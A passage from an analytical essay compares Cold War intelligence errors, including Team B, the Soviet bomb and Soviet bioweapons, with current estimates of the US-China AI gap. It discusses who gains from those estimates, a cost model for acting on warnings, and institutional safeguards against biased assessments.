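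Pipes's panel did worse on submarines. The agencies thought that the Soviet navy had little chance of tracking American missile submarines within ten years. The panel noted how much Moscow was spending on the problem and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed one that Americans had not noticed. This is the concealment fault described earlier for ACH, in which missing evidence is counted in favour of a hidden threat. The panel was right that analysts who understood the research so poorly shouldn't have been so sure it would fail. But that uncertainty justified a wider range of outcomes in both directions, and the panel widened it only towards Soviet success.

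When the committee wrote that the panel's make-up had predetermined the outcome, Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended the exercise, asked whether it was accusing the panel of dishonesty. But a panel's make-up can determine its conclusion even if every member is honest. Suppose ten experts sincerely put the chance of some Soviet breakthrough at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 75%. Their average is 36%, but an official who picks the three most worried for a panel will get an average of 62%.

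Wallop's better argument was that the estimates had been too low for a decade. As the Soviet missile force grew in the 1960s, analysts kept wrongly predicting that it would stop near the American number. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan added that a similar experiment in 1962 might have used a panel of people who had doubted the missile gap. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still weaken American assessments, including the habit of judging each weapons programme separately.

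Later evidence partly supports Team B. According to the History News Network, later interviews with Soviet officials supported the view that Moscow had wanted superiority. But they also suggested that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred, and Pipes's panel had gone further on both counts. The Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff judged that virtually all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*.

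Moynihan's remark about 1962 illustrates the flaw in the method, which is that each contrarian panel corrects for the previous error. The 1976 panel pushed estimates up because those of the 1960s had been too low. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts and found that nearly all those from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces.

The two technical panels did better. The committee found that their debates had real give-and-take and were useful, probably because the questions were narrow and both sides could argue from measurements. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate Soviet objectives with famous outsiders, and someone leaked the results to the press. The public heard an alarming account from the newspapers, but the published estimate changed less than they reported.

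### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The CIA's first estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, made in October 1946, was its best. It expected production to begin between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) uses declassified reports to show that the agency's analysts moved steadily towards the later date over the next two years. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" one, according to the Atomic Archive's reproduction of *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The Soviet Union tested its bomb about ten months before that earliest date. According to the National Security Archive, the analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date three days before President Truman announced the test.

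The analysts erred mostly because they had inferred from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. But Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

The analysts had evidence against the premise. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported in January 1947 that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and each month's shipment was enough to make 60 tons of uranium. Wartime aerial photographs supported the source's account, and shipping papers showed the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

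The CIA's analysts saw this evidence but gave more weight to their estimates of Soviet uranium ore. In June 1947 they wrote that the known ore could not support a programme of that size. Yet they estimated that the Soviet Union had about 500 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, enough to supply 60 tons a month for more than three years. The ore estimate was a reason to doubt a large, lasting programme, but a much weaker reason to doubt an early bomb.

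The case for structured techniques is strongest here. An analyst filling in a matrix has to judge how likely the calcium shipments would be if the Soviet programme were small, and they would be very unlikely. ACH improved this kind of judgment in the British trial. A key assumptions check would also have flagged the geological surveys, but it might not have changed the date. In the summer of 1948 the analysts learned that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought, and they kept their estimate of mid-1953.

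Steury suggests that these analysts, most of them physicists and engineers used to hard data, may also have distrusted reports from spies, a problem no worksheet would have addressed. None of the roughly 80 estimates the CIA had written since 1946 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and began a huge expansion of its own programme at about the same time. It hid most of the work in civilian institutes. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the West learned the full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

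American analysts knew that the Soviet programme existed. The CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984) judged that Soviet scientists were using genetic engineering to make new weapons. A year later, the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985) described a plan to keep small seed cultures in secret laboratories and convert civilian factories to weapons production within days or weeks. The analysts doubted that large quantities of the new agents existed yet, and they may have been right, but they lacked a sense of how many people and sites were involved.

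Zabrocka (2013), in *Under the Microscope*, blames the underestimate mainly on the nature of the research, because a laboratory studying plague for a vaccine looks much like one studying it for a weapon. Low priority and mirror-imaging also contributed. President Nixon had ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, which made it easy to suppose that Moscow had lost interest too.

More telling evidence included credible informants, odd activity seen in reconnaissance and implausible Soviet explanations for disease outbreaks, all listed in *Why the United States underestimated the Soviet BW threat* (Jaehnig, 2006). The worst outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, although a military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected district. ACH could have drawn attention to such a clue, but analysts would have needed better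 intelligence collection to count the institutes.

The same documents contain an overestimate. In 1984 and 1985, analysts treated "yellow rain", a supposed toxin attack in Southeast Asia, as an established case. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later found that the yellow spots were largely bee droppings. Agencies can inflate one part of a threat while missing most of another, so a general warning about bias in either direction would not have helped these analysts much.

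American policy may also have made the threat worse. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue that this may have strengthened Moscow's belief that America was cheating, in a book that FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises.

### Who gains from a large or small gap

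AI estimates share several weaknesses with these cases. The best evidence about a rival's unreleased models is missing, and a data centre that trains a civilian assistant can also train a military system. The estimates also reach the public through people with a stake in how high or low they are.

Anthropic sells frontier models, competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. The first figure agrees with CAISI's estimate of eight months. The second implies that distillation saved the Chinese companies three to 12 months. Nobody can check that saving directly, and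 it is the figure that best supports Anthropic's request for tighter controls.

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The same submission asked the government to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted material.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also describes the gap as small, but unlike Anthropic, he argues against export controls on chips. He called the controls a failure in May 2025, and that November he described China as "nanoseconds behind America". If China has nearly caught up despite the controls, Nvidia has a stronger case for selling there. A company that wants tighter controls and one that wants none can both cite a small gap, so an analyst can't infer a speaker's interest from the claimed size of the gap alone.

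Officials often benefit from an American lead. The Cipher Brief reported that during the Beijing summit in May 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was willing to talk about AI "because we are in the lead". Legislators who sponsor restrictions benefit more from a lead that is real but in danger. Two bills before Congress would give it a say over sales of advanced chips and penalise distillation, and both are easier to pass if members think chips and distillation explain China's progress. The House committee on China has concluded that DeepSeek built its models partly with restricted chips.

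The missile gap is the clearest precedent for estimates that matched agencies' budget interests. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, dissented with higher estimates, while the Army, which competed with it for money, dissented with lower ones. No public evidence suggests that an agency has skewed an AI estimate to protect its budget, but readers should still ask which office produced a figure and what else that office does.

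AI companies can also own the newspapers that report on them. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post, reported that the American lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. The article disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. It also quoted the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who said, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

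A claim that serves the speaker's interests can still be true, but one that goes against them is stronger evidence. DeepSeek's admission that it trailed the leaders is an example, since the company gains customers by seeming close to the leaders.

### The word "race"

Some scholars argue that the language of an AI race inflates the threat before anyone has estimated it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, made the best-known version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race could do harm even if no country was racing, because it makes AI look like a contest with one winner, encourages developers to neglect safety, and makes rivals less willing to cooperate.

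The word "race" also changes how officials read a measurement. In a race, any shrinking of the lead is bad news, so "the gap fell from eight months to six" sounds like a growing danger. Whether the danger has grown depends on what the rival can now do and wants to do. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told The Cipher Brief that AI poses a portfolio of threats rather than a single one, including hacking, propaganda, copied models and military use. A single lag in months can't describe all of these.

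The word "race" is sometimes accurate. American and Chinese companies do compete to release the best model, and Xi has told the Politburo to "win the advantage". But race language can also lead officials to underestimate a threat, because a country that thinks it is ahead may feel safe. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argued in The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use faster. On that view, a six-month American lead in models would matter little if the Chinese army adopted AI two years sooner. Analysts can avoid both inflating and underestimating a threat by naming the ability, the user and the date instead of describing a race.

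### When early warning is worth false alarms

Many officials would accept some threat inflation to avoid being surprised. The National Security Archive lists the surprise Soviet atomic test of 1949 among the causes of NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that called for massive military spending. If missing a threat would do far more harm than a false alarm, a government should act even on a threat that probably isn't real.

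Simple arithmetic shows when this holds. Let $p$ be the probability that the threat is real and $C$ the cost of responding. If the threat is real, the response avoids a loss $A$. If it isn't, the response does extra harm $F$, for example by provoking the rival or making officials ignore the next warning. Responding is worthwhile when

$$pA > C + (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C+F}{A+F}$$

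The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars, for a warning that a rival is secretly building a dangerous AI system.

| Response | Cost ($C$) | Loss avoided if the threat is real ($A$) | Extra harm if it isn't ($F$) | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more evidence | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| Secure networks and model weights | 2 | 20 | 0 | 10% |
| Start a crash programme to build it first | 10 | 50 | 30 | 50% |

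Suppose an unbiased estimate gives a warning a 15% chance of being true. The government should collect more evidence and secure its networks, even though the warning is probably false. It should not start the crash programme, which would lose about 28 billion dollars on average. If threat inflation raises the estimate to 60%, the programme will wrongly appear well worth the money.

Underestimation can also be costly. If the true probability is 60% and analysts report 20%, the government passes up a crash programme worth about 8 billion on average. With these figures the false alarm costs more than the miss, but a larger avoidable loss would reverse that. If the avoidable loss were 200 billion instead of 50 billion, the crash programme would be worthwhile at any probability above about 17%.

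The argument for early warning is therefore good for cheap, harmless responses and weaker for drastic ones that could start the race they are meant to win. It also never justifies raising the estimate, because officials already account for the serious harm a missed threat could do when they set a low threshold for acting. An analyst who raises an estimate from 8% to 20% "to be safe" counts that harm a second time, without telling the people who have to pay for the response.

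### Safeguards outside the analyst's head

Some safeguards don't depend on the analyst's reasoning. They change who asks the question, who sees the working and who checks the answer.

One safeguard is to word the question neutrally. Pipes's panel was asked whether there was a good case for a darker view, and a clever team can make a good case for most things. "How likely is it that the Soviet navy can track our submarines by 1986?" would have allowed an answer in either direction. The committee's rule was that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers". It also wanted the National Security Council to commission comparisons of American and Soviet strength separately from the estimates. For AI, this would mean that the office measuring China's models did not also recommend export controls, whereas Harrigan's proposed Pentagon cell would do both.

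Publishing methods lets outsiders find mistakes. Because CAISI published its scores and its weighting, critics could show how much the eight-month figure depended on both. Outsiders cannot check secret estimates this way. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in a 2004 article on the Iraq war that a government's control of intelligence is one reason public debate fails to correct inflated threats. Senator Gary Hart, the strongest critic of Team B on the committee, proposed that the CIA's director regularly release what was safe to publish, so that leaks would no longer shape the debate. But publishing can also reveal intelligence gaps to a rival. If Kent's note had been published in 1961, Moscow would have learned exactly what American sensors could not detect. Estimates of published AI models carry much less of this risk, since anyone can download and test many of them.

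Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, and that nobody can assess an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He was right, and the remedy is to score estimates once the outcomes are known. Scores for threat estimates should show whether the errors run too high or too low, which a Brier score doesn't. If an office gives 50 alarming events an average probability of 30%, about 15 should happen. If only five do, the office has been inflating threats, and if 25 do, it has been underestimating them. The CIA's 1989 review found this kind of one-sided error, but some of the forecasts were by then 15 years old, whereas forecasts about AI models can be checked within months.

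Independent review is hard to get right. The 40 advisers of 1958 and 1959 were independent but did not correct the missile estimate. The 1976 panel was independent of the agencies but not of the board, which wanted a different answer. The British analysts were useful because they brought different assumptions to the same evidence. The joint test of Kimi K3 by CAISI and the British institute could be useful in the same way if each side writes down its conclusion before seeing the other's.

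The committee recommended outside critics with a broad range of views. An agency could go further and appoint two panels, one to argue that its estimate of Chinese AI capabilities is too high and one to argue that it is too low. Someone with no stake in the answer would choose the members, and each panel would have to assign probabilities to events that could happen within a year.
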